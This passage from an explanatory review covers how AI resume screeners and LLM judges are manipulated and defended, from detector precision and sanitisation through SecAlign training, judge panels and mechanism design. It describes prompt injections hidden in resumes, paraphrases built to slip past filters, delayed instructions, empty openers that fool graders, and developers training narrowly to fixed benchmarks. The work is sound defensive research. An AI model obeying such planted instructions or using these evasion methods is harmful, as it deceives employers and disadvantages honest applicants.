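A detector's precision depends on how common manipulation is. Let m be the share of subjects who manipulate, r the detector's recall, and f the share of honest subjects it flags by mistake. Then

precision = r·m / (r·m + f·(1 − m))

Suppose a detector flags 90% of manipulated resumes and 5% of honest ones. If half of all applicants manipulate their resumes, its precision (the share of flagged resumes that are manipulated) is 95%. If 1% do, then among 10,000 applicants it flags 90 of the 100 manipulators and 495 honest people, and its precision is 15%.

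*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows this effect with general injection detectors. One detector wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless texts, but its precision fell from 89% when one text in ten was an injection to 7% when one in a thousand was. About one resume in a hundred contains hidden text, and at that rate the same formula gives a precision of around 43%. HCD does much better at that rate because it wrongly flags only about 0.2% of honest resumes.

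False alarms also affect some people more than others. Shire and Kim's detector flagged nearly a third of the harmless texts on security topics that they took from public collections. After they retrained it with 419 harmless examples of their own, its false alarm rate on similar examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but its rate on the public texts stayed at 31%. They didn't test resumes, but such a filter might flag the resume of an engineer who lists experience in defending against prompt injection.

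### Is 1% really a lower bound?

HCD flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1% of the collection. Zhang and colleagues call this count a conservative lower bound because HCD may have missed some, but it also includes resumes that HCD flagged wrongly. At a precision of 86.1%, about 1,750 of the 2,030 contain deliberate hidden text, or 0.9% of the collection. This estimate assumes that HCD is equally precise on the 1,037 resumes it flagged from employers' tracking systems, none of which were in the hand check.

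To look for missed cases, the researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 resumes that neither detector had flagged, and found no hidden text. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for this kind of result. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

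With n at 100, the limit is 3%, so the detectors could have missed up to about 1,800 manipulated resumes, more than twice as many as they found. Even if they had missed as many as they found, a check of 100 would have found nothing about three times in ten. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 resumes, which is slow because the checker has to compare each resume's whole text with the page.

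The overlap between the detectors suggests that they missed far fewer. HCD missed 41 of the 558 manipulated resumes that VDA found, or 7%. If it missed the same share of all manipulated resumes, there were about 737 in total, and 13 escaped both detectors. But this calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is doubtful. Both look for text that doesn't show on the page, and both rely on GPT-5 to decide whether it is deliberate, so the same disguise could fool both.

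On this evidence, HCD's count may be slightly too high, since it flagged 793 resumes and the best estimate of the true number is 724 to 737. It is fair to describe the rate as "about 1%" but not as "at least 1%", and it could still be nearly 4%. When hireEZ (2025) announced its detection product, it gave a figure of 3% to 5% from internal tests, but that figure covers "hidden or misleading content", a broader category that the company didn't define.

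### Marking an answer against the wrong reference

When a grader has a reference answer, it is possible to test for manipulation without looking for suspicious text. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) have the judge mark each submission twice, first with the true answer in the prompt and then with an unrelated false one, such as "Penguin" as the name of a singer's backing group. The second prompt states that the false answer is the only correct one.

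An honest correct answer passes when the judge marks it against the correct reference answer and fails when the judge marks it against one it doesn't match. A submission that fails the first marking is just wrong, but one that passes both is suspect, because the judge accepted it regardless of the reference.

The method targets what the paper calls *blind attacks*, which the subject writes without knowing the true answer. Formally, for any two reference answers a₁ and a₂, a blind attack has the same chance of acceptance:

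P(accept | question, submission, a₁) = P(accept | question, submission, a₂)

The researchers argue that someone who knew the true answer would simply submit it. For each of 600 questions from six collections, they gave every judge a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The attack was just the question slightly reworded.

| Judge | Attacks accepted, one marking | Attacks accepted, two markings | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
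|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The method needs a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B often accepted correct answers even when they contradicted the false reference, so the method flagged most of the honest subjects that had answered correctly for manipulation.

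The wording of the prompts probably makes both the attack and the defence look stronger than they are. In the first marking, the prompt instructed the judge to accept any submission that "aligns with the question". A reworded question does align with it, so accepting one was arguably correct under the prompt. The second prompt repeated this rule and added that it applied even to a paraphrase, effectively describing the attack. Liu and colleagues report no results for other kinds of blind attack. They chose this one after finding in early experiments that recent models were fairly resistant to direct instructions. In principle the method should also catch the empty openers from the training run that Zhao and colleagues describe, provided the judge accepts them regardless of the reference.

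Here too, a flag is less reliable when attacks are rare. In the experiment, a third of the submissions were attacks. Suppose instead that ten of 1,000 exam answers are attacks, and half of the honest answers are correct. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method would flag nine or ten of the attacks and about 17 honest answers, nearly all of them correct.

A resume has no reference answer to replace, but an employer could replace the job, for example by having the screener score a payroll officer's resume for a post as a tree surgeon. If the resume does well there too, it may contain an order to the judge or a false notice about the requirements, though some resumes would honestly suit both jobs. The test wouldn't catch hidden payroll skills, because they help only with payroll jobs, as Ruth's real skills do. Liu and colleagues didn't try a test like this.

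### What the detectors can't find

If Ruth writes in ordinary black type that she spent two years in a pensions office where she never worked, the page matches the extracted text and her score against the tree surgeon's job stays low. Only checking the claim itself, for example by calling the pensions office, can expose it. This is a large gap, because invented experience fooled every resume judge that Mu and colleagues tested. Praise and confident wording also leave no discrepancy, and an employer couldn't ban them without deciding how well people may speak of themselves. People have also got injections past published filters by rewording or translating them.

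Some employers look for AI-written text instead, but it is a poor sign of manipulation because applicants can use a chatbot to make a true resume clearer, or lie without one. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) tells job seekers that matching their wording to the advertisement and explaining their results clearly is "communication", not gaming, and warns that AI-text detectors make errors. Even with a perfect detector, employers would still have to check whether the resume is true.

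### What a false accusation costs

An accusation of hiding text can have serious consequences. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for putting invisible text in a petition to influence the court's AI tools. A job applicant accused of hiding text usually loses only that job, but she may never learn why, and other employers who use the same software may flag the same file.

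At the rates in the hand check, HCD would flag about 128 of every 10,000 resumes, 18 of them by mistake. An employer that automatically rejects flagged resumes would turn down those 18 applicants because of a watermark or an odd footer.

The other 110 resumes contain hidden text that looks like manipulation, but the applicants may not have put it there. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, says in Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026) that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. The hand check examined only the files, so it couldn't distinguish these applicants from the rest. Hidden text can also have other purposes. Murray found a CV whose hidden instruction asked for a story about cartoon characters, and a paper whose authors had hidden text only to catch reviewers using a chatbot. At NeurIPS, a reviewer initially rejected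 a paper over text that the conference organisers had planted.

An employer can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate. Breezy HR, which sells recruiting software, advises its customers to use detections as "signals, not verdicts" and have a person review them. HCD and VDA make this review easy because they report the exact words they found. A recruiter can check in a minute whether the words are really hidden, then show them to the applicant and ask where they came from. The applicant can then send a clean copy if the words came from a bad template, or prove any hidden skills that are real.

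If the employer only wants a fair score, it can remove the hidden text before the judge reads the resume and doesn't have to work out who put the text there.

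## Can the judge be made harder to influence?

Employers can make it harder for applicants to influence a judge with hidden text or simple instructions. They can remove text that a person couldn't see, keep the remaining text separate from the judge's instructions, and choose a model that its developer has trained to ignore instructions in outside text. These measures don't change what an applicant could gain by cheating, and they do little about lies in visible text.

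Suppose Martin Hale applies for the same payroll job as Ruth Adeyemi. In white text on his resume, he orders the screener to recommend him and lists pension skills he lacks. In black text, he calls himself an outstanding professional and claims two years of experience in a pensions office where he never worked.

### Showing the judge only what a person would see

The software that prepares resumes for the judge can leave out any text that isn't visible on the page, which removes both of Martin's white passages. An honest applicant whose file contains an invisible watermark loses only the watermark.

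Barach's ResumeShield does this for resumes in HTML, the format of web pages. It drops everything a browser wouldn't display, deletes invisible characters, and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones. The last step might garble a name written in Cyrillic. ResumeShield doesn't yet handle PDFs. For those, an employer could turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it, which would occasionally misread a word.

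### Putting a fence around the resume

ResumeShield then puts the remaining text between two markers, after deleting any copies of the markers from the resume so that an applicant can't end the marked section early. A line in the employer's instructions tells the model that the marked text is untrusted and that it must not follow instructions there. Barach calls this channel separation.

He tested it on 104 invented resumes, 72 of which contained an instruction to the screener. He delivered the instruction using nine techniques: six kept it off the visible page, two disguised its characters, and one left it in plain sight. For each technique, he used both well-known phrasings and paraphrases chosen to avoid the tool's own filter, as an applicant who had studied the filter might.

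An attack counted only if it affected the screening. The screener had to follow the instruction, raise the score by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same resume without the instruction, or move the applicant up to the best verdict. This is a better measure than counting how many instructions get through, but the 10-point margin is wide compared with the average effect of 2.6 points that Wanjura and colleagues found on three strong models.

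| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Deleting known instruction phrases | 44 |
| Removing text that isn't displayed | 24 |
| All filters, no fence | 12 |
| Fence, no filters | 0 |
| Fence and filters | 0 |

Twelve attacks got past all the filters, the same as the number of paraphrased instructions in text that a browser would display. The tool's detector also did worse on paraphrases, catching 32 of 36 compared with all 36 of the standard phrasings. The four it missed were in text that a recruiter could see.

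The two zeros in the table don't show how well the fence would work with a real model, because Barach's screener was a simple program that obeyed instructions outside the fence and never obeyed any inside it. The fence therefore could not fail, even against paraphrases. Barach acknowledges this and expects some attacks to succeed against a real model. The resumes were also synthetic and short, averaging about 460 characters. Roy and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for separation because it used real models, and instructions rarely succeeded once the prompt had a clear boundary.

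### Training models to respect the fence

Developers can train a model to treat fenced text as data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes three generations of this method. The first, StruQ, puts outside text in its own type of message, with markers that the outside text can't contain, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part.

The second, SecAlign, trains on pairs of answers. For example, the trusted part asks for a recipe, the outside text names a dish, and the developer has added an unrelated question about yoga to the outside text. The good answer is the recipe, and the bad one is about yoga. With π₀ for the model before training and π for the model during training, as in the section on reward models, the training increases

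β log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − β log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))

This is zero at the start. It grows as the model becomes more likely to give the good answer and less likely to give the bad one.

During training, SecAlign always put the extra instruction at the end of the input, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When the last instruction was the user's real request, the model sometimes produced nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the extra instructions at the beginning and uses the model's own earlier answers as examples. In one test of AI agents, moving the instructions raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

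With this training, the success rate of injected instructions on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.7% to 0.5% on one set of text tasks and from 99.7% to 4.0% on another. None of its scores on eight tests of usefulness fell by more than 2.7 percentage points.

Other researchers have since tested the trained model. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), plain injected instructions succeeded 18.7% of the time before the training and never after it. But instructions that took effect only later in the conversation still worked on the trained model 11.8% of the time. These delayed instructions could affect a screener that also interviews the applicant, but not one that only reads the resume once. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 5% of the time with the training and 16% without it, and warns that such figures depend heavily on the prompt's layout and on the scoring. For example,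 some scoring rules count an unreadable answer as a defeated attack.

Most employers rent a model and can't train it themselves, so they depend on its developer to make it harder to influence. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions from different sources and raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

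Newer models do better still. OpenAI's August 2026 figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, show that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

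Results like these depend on the attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

These tests also mostly involve agents, and SecAlign's training examples contain requests unrelated to the model's task. Like the detector DataSentinel, a model trained this way may do worse against an order such as Martin's, in which he only tells the judge to do its normal task in his favour. The training may also not help against his list of pension skills, because the list contains no instruction.

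### Warnings and training on real resumes

Mu and colleagues tested two defences on the resume attacks described earlier. One was a sentence in the prompt telling the judge to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other was extra training that taught the model to point out unrelated instructions the researchers had inserted into 10,000 general examples, none of them resumes. The table gives results for one judge, apparently the small model Qwen3 8B.

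| | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction succeeds | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden keywords succeed | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented experience succeeds | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Altered requirements succeed | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Average of the four | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Honest applicants accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

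The warning did not help against altered requirements, perhaps because the judge treated them as the employer's own words. Training did help there, but the warning helped more than training did against keywords and invented experience, which contain no instruction to point out.

Both defences made the judge stricter with honest applicants. The warning cut the average success rate of attacks by 24% and the acceptance rate of honest applicants by 27%, so in relative terms honest applicants lost slightly more than cheats. Training did better, cutting them by 36% and 22%. The two together cut attack success by 62% and honest acceptances by 42%. A judge that rejected everybody would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the honest acceptance rate in the last row.

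Mu and colleagues call these extra rejections false, but compare them only with the same judge's earlier verdicts. Some of these applicants may have been unqualified. It would be hard to say how many, because three people with hiring experience agreed on whether to accept or reject in only 25 of 61 cases.

The warning's effect also varied by judge. On GPT-4o mini, it cut the average attack success rate from 39% to 12%. On GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it cut the success rate of instructions from 83% to 8%, but that of invented experience only from nearly 100% to 86%. Mu and colleagues don't report how the warning affected honest applicants on those judges.

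### Turning the resume into fixed fields

An employer can also keep the applicant's prose away from the model that makes the decision. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that one model read the resumes one at a time and fill in a fixed form for each, with fields such as years of experience and whether the applicant has a degree. A second model or an ordinary program then ranks the forms.

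Ruth's form might show four years of payroll work, 60 people on the payroll and a pass in the pension exam. A number or a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction. The form has no field for Martin's claim to be an outstanding professional, so it leaves that out too. The first model reads one resume at a time, so nothing Martin writes can affect how it reads Ruth's.

The fields have to be narrow for this to work, since inserted text was often most effective in structured fields in Mu and colleagues' experiment. A form that copies job titles word for word still lets the applicant write to the judge, so the software should match the titles to a fixed list.

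Instructions can still influence the first model. If it followed Martin's order, it might write down ten years of payroll work instead of one. The design stops the order from directly affecting the final decision, but *Design Patterns* warns that malicious instructions in a resume can still raise its ranking. The form also leaves out anything its designer didn't think to include, such as Ruth moving her company to new payroll software.

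### Asking for quoted evidence

A less drastic option is to have the judge consider each requirement separately and copy out the line of the resume that meets it. Ordinary software can then check that the quoted line appears in the cleaned text and give no credit for a requirement without a matching quote. General praise earns no credit this way because it doesn't meet a specific requirement. The recruiter also gets a short list of claims to check.

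Nobody seems to have measured how well this protects a resume screener, and experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect depends on the procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) padded one of two competing answers with fluent but redundant text and compared several judging procedures. On a measure of how strongly the padding influenced the verdict, one structured procedure, PBP, scored between 0 and 0.18 on five models, while an ordinary prompt scored between 0.35 and 0.70. But another procedure, SCoT, made judges easier to influence than the ordinary prompt did.

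### Comparing answers with a reference

Graders have an easier job when they know the right answer. In answer matching, the judge only decides whether a free-text answer agrees with a reference answer. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether three cheap tricks could raise scores. They took about 3,600 exam questions, removed the multiple-choice options, and had two models answer them normally and in three other ways:

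- at much greater length
- vaguely, with several possible answers when unsure
- with the likeliest answer first and a contradictory one later

Four models, either the same as those used earlier or different, then compared the answers with the references. The tricks generally lowered scores. The main exception was Gemma 2 2B, a very small judge that sometimes accepted every answer in a set.

Yes-or-no verdicts were harder to game than partial credit. On one set of questions, vague answers turned a fail into a pass at most 9.4% of the time, whichever models were used. When judges gave scores from 0 to 1, vague answers raised the score 13% to 49% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because any rise counted as a success under partial credit, and the measure ignores answers whose scores fell. But average scores also tended to rise under partial credit. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote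 the answers, vagueness raised the average in seven of eight comparisons, by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Khatore and colleagues' claim that only Gemma rewarded the tricks is therefore slightly too strong.

The tricks may also have failed partly because they made the answers worse. The researchers told the models writing vague answers that accuracy wasn't required. They also used the same prompts for every question and did not search for text that would sway the judge. Zhao and colleagues' training run was in effect such a search, and it produced empty openers that a judge accepted even when given the reference answer.

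None of this applies to resumes or essays. An exam question about the wavelength of light has one correct answer, and an answer that hedges between two values doesn't match it. The payroll advertisement describes what the employer wants, but it contains no true account of Martin's career to compare with his resume. Two excellent essays on the same question can disagree about almost everything, so a model essay can't serve as a reference either. An employer can still ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the resume shows three years of payroll work, but the judge will only check whether Martin claims that experience.

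### Using several judges

A resume tuned to influence one model may not influence another, so an employer could have several models vote. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 15% to 27% of the time against committees of five different models and 10% to 19% against committees of seven. Mixed committees did better than committees of similar models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* calls committees the strongest defence in that study, where attacks evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time.

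These results look surprisingly good given how well attacks transfer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack on one open model also works on another 50% to 63% of the time. Suppose a text that fools one judge has a 55% chance of fooling each of the others, independently. It would fool a majority of three judges 80% of the time, and a majority of seven about 75% of the time. The committees must have contained judges much harder to fool than this, and an employer can't assume that any seven models would do as well.

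Judges also make the same honest mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together were worth only 1.4 judges.

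Strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did, so using different companies didn't help. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, which probably explains some of the shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation on their main test, and giving small models one common kind of reinforcement learning didn't raise it.

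Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information, because they tend to fail on different items. A panel of six strong and five small models gave as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but it wasn't always more accurate than the three strong models alone. On one collection, the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models. On a harder collection, it was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0%.

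Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five accounted for most of that. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge roughly tied with the panel on one collection and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Earlier work had found that panels do better than the average judge. Kohli's comparison favours the single judge somewhat, because he picked the best one after seeing the results. Someone choosing a judge in advance would need cases with trusted answers to identify the best one.

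Another problem with resumes is that models differ greatly in how strict they are. Mu and colleagues had three models rate 463 honest pairs of jobs and candidates. One accepted 80% of the candidates, one 46% and one 20%. A majority vote among such judges will often match the middle one's decision, so the employer's choice of panel partly determines how many candidates get through.

Panels should help most against text that exploits a quirk of one model. They should help least against text that any reader would believe.

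### A lie that reads as true

After all these steps, Martin's resume still lists two years in a pensions office. The extraction software keeps the line because it is in black type. Training the model to ignore instructions doesn't help, because the line contains no instructions. The line fits the field for pension experience, the judge can quote it exactly, and every member of a panel can accept it without reasoning incorrectly.

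A careful judge might catch a clumsy lie, such as two full-time jobs with overlapping dates. But suppose a third applicant really worked in that office, and Martin copies her resume, changing only the name and contact details. Any judge that reads only the resumes, and rightly ignores the names, has to give both applicants the same score.

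## Can the rules be designed so that gaming does not pay?

If a judge can't tell Martin Hale's copied resume from a true one, the employer can still change what he gains by sending it. It can give less weight to whatever is easy to fake, rewrite every resume itself, or keep part of the test secret. It can also score a submission by how much it has in common with an independent account of the same thing, or check claims and penalise false ones.

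All five designs need conditions that hiring often doesn't meet. Only the reduced weights have been tested in an experiment where real people could earn money by gaming the rule. Researchers have tried the rewriting scheme, secret tests and information-based scores on simulated subjects or on texts they altered themselves. Conferences such as ICML already penalise real authors, but none of the work described here shows how many authors that deters.

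### Giving less weight to what people can fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision should depend on a score that people can inflate. In their model, people differ in quality, x, and in skill at gaming, g, and they inflate the score more when it matters more. If the employer gives the score a weight of w, a simple version is

score = x + wg

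The employer estimates quality as w times the score, plus a constant. Suppose that x and g are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. The average squared error is then

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight. The second is the noise from gaming, which grows quickly as the weight rises because a higher weight attracts more gaming and lets more of it affect the decision.

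An employer who learned the weight from honest resumes would set it at 1. Once applicants respond by gaming their resumes, the error is 1, the same as if the employer ignored the resumes. If the employer keeps retraining on the gamed resumes, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error falls to 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which lowers the error to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove that, for rules of this kind, the best weight is closer to zero than the one retraining settles on. At 0.68 the weight already fits the data as well as possible, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative.

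The employer would find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Applicants game less at that weight, and the employer's own data then suggest a weight of 0.74. A new analyst would reasonably recommend raising it, and the gaming would return. The economist Ian Ball, whose related work Frankel and Kartik summarise, studies an intermediary that combines several features into one score. If a screening company did this and passed on only the combined score, the employer couldn't restore the weight on the easily faked features.

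Competition is a harder problem. Martin probably sends much the same resume to 50 employers, so if one employer gives it less weight, he games barely any less, and that employer just uses less information than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admissions tests. In such markets, a regulator or an agreement among the institutions would have to set the lower weight.

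### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use apps that base small-loan decisions on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi. The researchers couldn't legally lend money, so the app paid participants according to its guesses about them.

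The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use. They then offered randomly chosen payments for single habits, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, to measure how easily people could change each one. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high-income. Some participants knew only this target. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn with different habits.

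The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and deducted money for outgoing texts. The researchers estimated that calls were about 17 times as costly to manipulate as texts, so their robust formula cut the weight on outgoing texts by 73% but the weight on calls by only 13%. The table shows the typical error in the payment (the root mean squared error) for three targets: income, score on an intelligence test, and overall phone activity.

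| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust formula | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard formula by 23%, but raised the error of the robust formula developed by Björkegren and colleagues by only 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31. They report an increase of no more than 8% for their method because they compare the robust formula's error when disclosed with the standard formula's error when hidden ($4.00).

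The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a published rule and that a designer can plan for their response. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in income and intelligence. Every formula's error was larger than the average payment of about $3. Each of the four conditions in the table also had fewer than 260 person-weeks of data.

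Few employers could run such an experiment to measure manipulation costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested hypothetical survey questions as a substitute in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a newer version of their paper. The survey estimates of the cost of sending extra texts were about 100 times too high. In the researchers' model, the income formula based on the survey still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs would give. For intelligence, even the measured costs would give almost no improvement.

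A prompted language model has no list of feature weights that an employer could lower. The employer could instead have the model fill in a fixed form, then combine the fields with an ordinary formula. The formula could give little weight to a cover letter's similarity to the job advertisement, which had the most influence on the judges that Pagan and colleagues tested. It could give more weight to an exam certificate that the employer can check.

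### Rewriting every resume

If applicants gain by having a good chatbot polish their resumes, the employer can polish every resume. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer's software rewrite each submitted resume with a language model and score both versions. The applicant passes if either version reaches the threshold.

Their model divides a resume into substance, such as experience and education, and style, such as vocabulary and organisation. A language model leaves the substance alone and replaces the style with a random draw that depends on the language model, not on the applicant's writing. Two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but one has access to better language models. The employer can't see who belongs to which group, and it uses a scorer that it bought and can't change.

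The researchers tested 50 resumes from the right occupation and 50 from other occupations for each of two technology jobs. An open-source program scored each resume's relevance. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the unqualified resumes for a product manager's job, the scores rose to about what the qualified resumes had scored before rewriting. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 made little difference on average, and some resumes scored lower after a rewrite.

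Suppose that qualified applicants with a good model pass 60% of the time and equally qualified applicants without one pass 20% of the time. The employer's rewrite passes 60% of the time, independently of the submitted version. With p for the submitted version and r for the rewrite, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

The two groups now pass 84% and 68% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 16, because each extra rewrite multiplies it by 1 − r, or 0.4. A second rewrite would reduce it to 6.4 points. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the outcomes converge exponentially on a decision that doesn't depend on the group. The scheme also makes gaming less worthwhile, since paying for a better chatbot now raises the pass rate by 16 points instead of 40.

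Cohen and colleagues' guarantees of better accuracy and fairness depend on the assumption that the employer accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. Unqualified applicants can't pass a threshold that strict, however well a model writes, so a second chance can only help qualified ones. Real thresholds let some unqualified people through. If an unqualified applicant's two versions each independently have a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 19% of the time, and the employer has to raise the threshold and give up part of the benefit.

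The example also assumes that the rewrite is independent of the resume the applicant sent. The researchers' trials cast some doubt on this, since a second rewrite with the same model changed a resume little. In the extreme case, the employer's version would always score the same as a resume the applicant had already polished, and the applicants with a good model would stay at 60%.

Cohen and colleagues report that the scheme improved accuracy and fairness in trials on real resumes with an open-source scorer. The researchers did the rewriting themselves, so the trials don't show how applicants would respond to the scheme.

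A rewrite also preserves Martin's invented job, because it counts as substance in this model. If he includes an instruction, the rewriting model will also read it and may keep it in the rewrite. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts, but checked only a sample of the results. If the employer's software gives Ruth Adeyemi a qualification she never claimed, the employer has falsified her application.

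### Making acceptance partly random

A published rule can discourage gaming if a slightly better score only slightly raises the chance of a favorable decision. Frankel and Kartik mention Braverman and Garg, who argue for random decisions of this kind.

In the earlier example, two groups of applicants pay 5 and 2.5 per unit to inflate their scores. The best single threshold makes one wrong decision in ten, and the employer can only choose which group bears the mistakes. Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 1 at a score of 0.7, or very slightly more slowly. An applicant who adds 0.1 to her score then gains at most 0.25 and pays at least 0.25, so nobody has a reason to inflate.

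The employer accepts a quarter of the unqualified people between 0.3 and 0.5 and rejects a quarter of the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7. One decision in ten is again wrong, but both groups now face the same odds and nobody wastes effort on gaming.

An employer may still find it hard to tell a qualified applicant that she lost a lottery. The calculation also depends on larger lies taking more effort, so a gradual rise in the chance of acceptance won't discourage applicants from writing instructions to the judge.

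### Hiding the rule

Many organisations keep their criteria secret instead. Theorists disagree with practitioners about how well this works. In 2021, Ghalme and colleagues called the harm that secrecy can do to the decision-maker the "price of opacity".

Shao and colleagues explain one way that keeping a decision rule secret can backfire. When job applicants know an employer's rule, those who can't satisfy it leave their resumes alone, so the employer sees their real features and can learn from any mistake it makes. If applicants instead have to guess the rule from past decisions, they change their resumes hoping it will help, and the employer sees a version that many different people could have sent.

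In the worst case, this multiplies the employer's mistakes by either the number of possible originals or 1/(1 − γ), depending on the situation. Here γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, the second factor is 10.

The Kenyan experiment suggests the opposite, because both formulas made smaller errors when hidden. But its participants had little chance to learn a hidden formula, since the researchers never gave anyone a hidden version of a target after showing that person the disclosed one. The experiment therefore measures how well secrecy works before people have had time to learn the formula, whereas Shao and colleagues study what happens when people have seen earlier rules. Employers who use the same screener for years, while applicants compare notes online, are probably closer to the second situation.

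### Private tests for AI models

An organisation that tests AI models can publish its method but keep the questions secret. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks instead, developers have a reason to train for those tasks and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed set can reliably prevent this if it omits some important tasks.

One proposal is for the tester to choose the tasks at random from a private pool after the developer has finished the model. The developer doesn't know what the pool contains, so its best response is to prepare for everything it thinks might be there. That may include abilities the tester never thought of.

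Let B be the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. If the test draws a single task, the loss to society from the developer's choice is at most

4B · TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the tasks the developer expects and the tasks that matter in real use. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The loss can't exceed B in any case, so the formula adds nothing unless TV is below a quarter.

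Each round of testing also reveals some tasks. For a developer that starts with the right expectations, Truong and colleagues bound the loss after t rounds by

4B · kt / (kt + N)

where k is the number of tasks revealed each round and N is the number of tasks that matter. This reaches B once kt is a third of N. With 400 tasks, revealing ten each round exhausts the guarantee by the 14th round, and revealing one each round does so by the 134th. But a score based on one task has about ten times the variance of a score based on ten, so a tester who reveals less also publishes a less reliable ranking.

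The remedy is to keep adding tasks that fill gaps in the pool. Truong and colleagues simulated this with the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large collection of exam questions, from which they estimated eight underlying skills. The simulated tester had tasks for only four of these skills, and the developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight. Without new tasks, the developer's choices got steadily worse for society over 200 rounds. With regular additions, the loss to society rose at first and then fell. No real developer took part, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to audit a private test.

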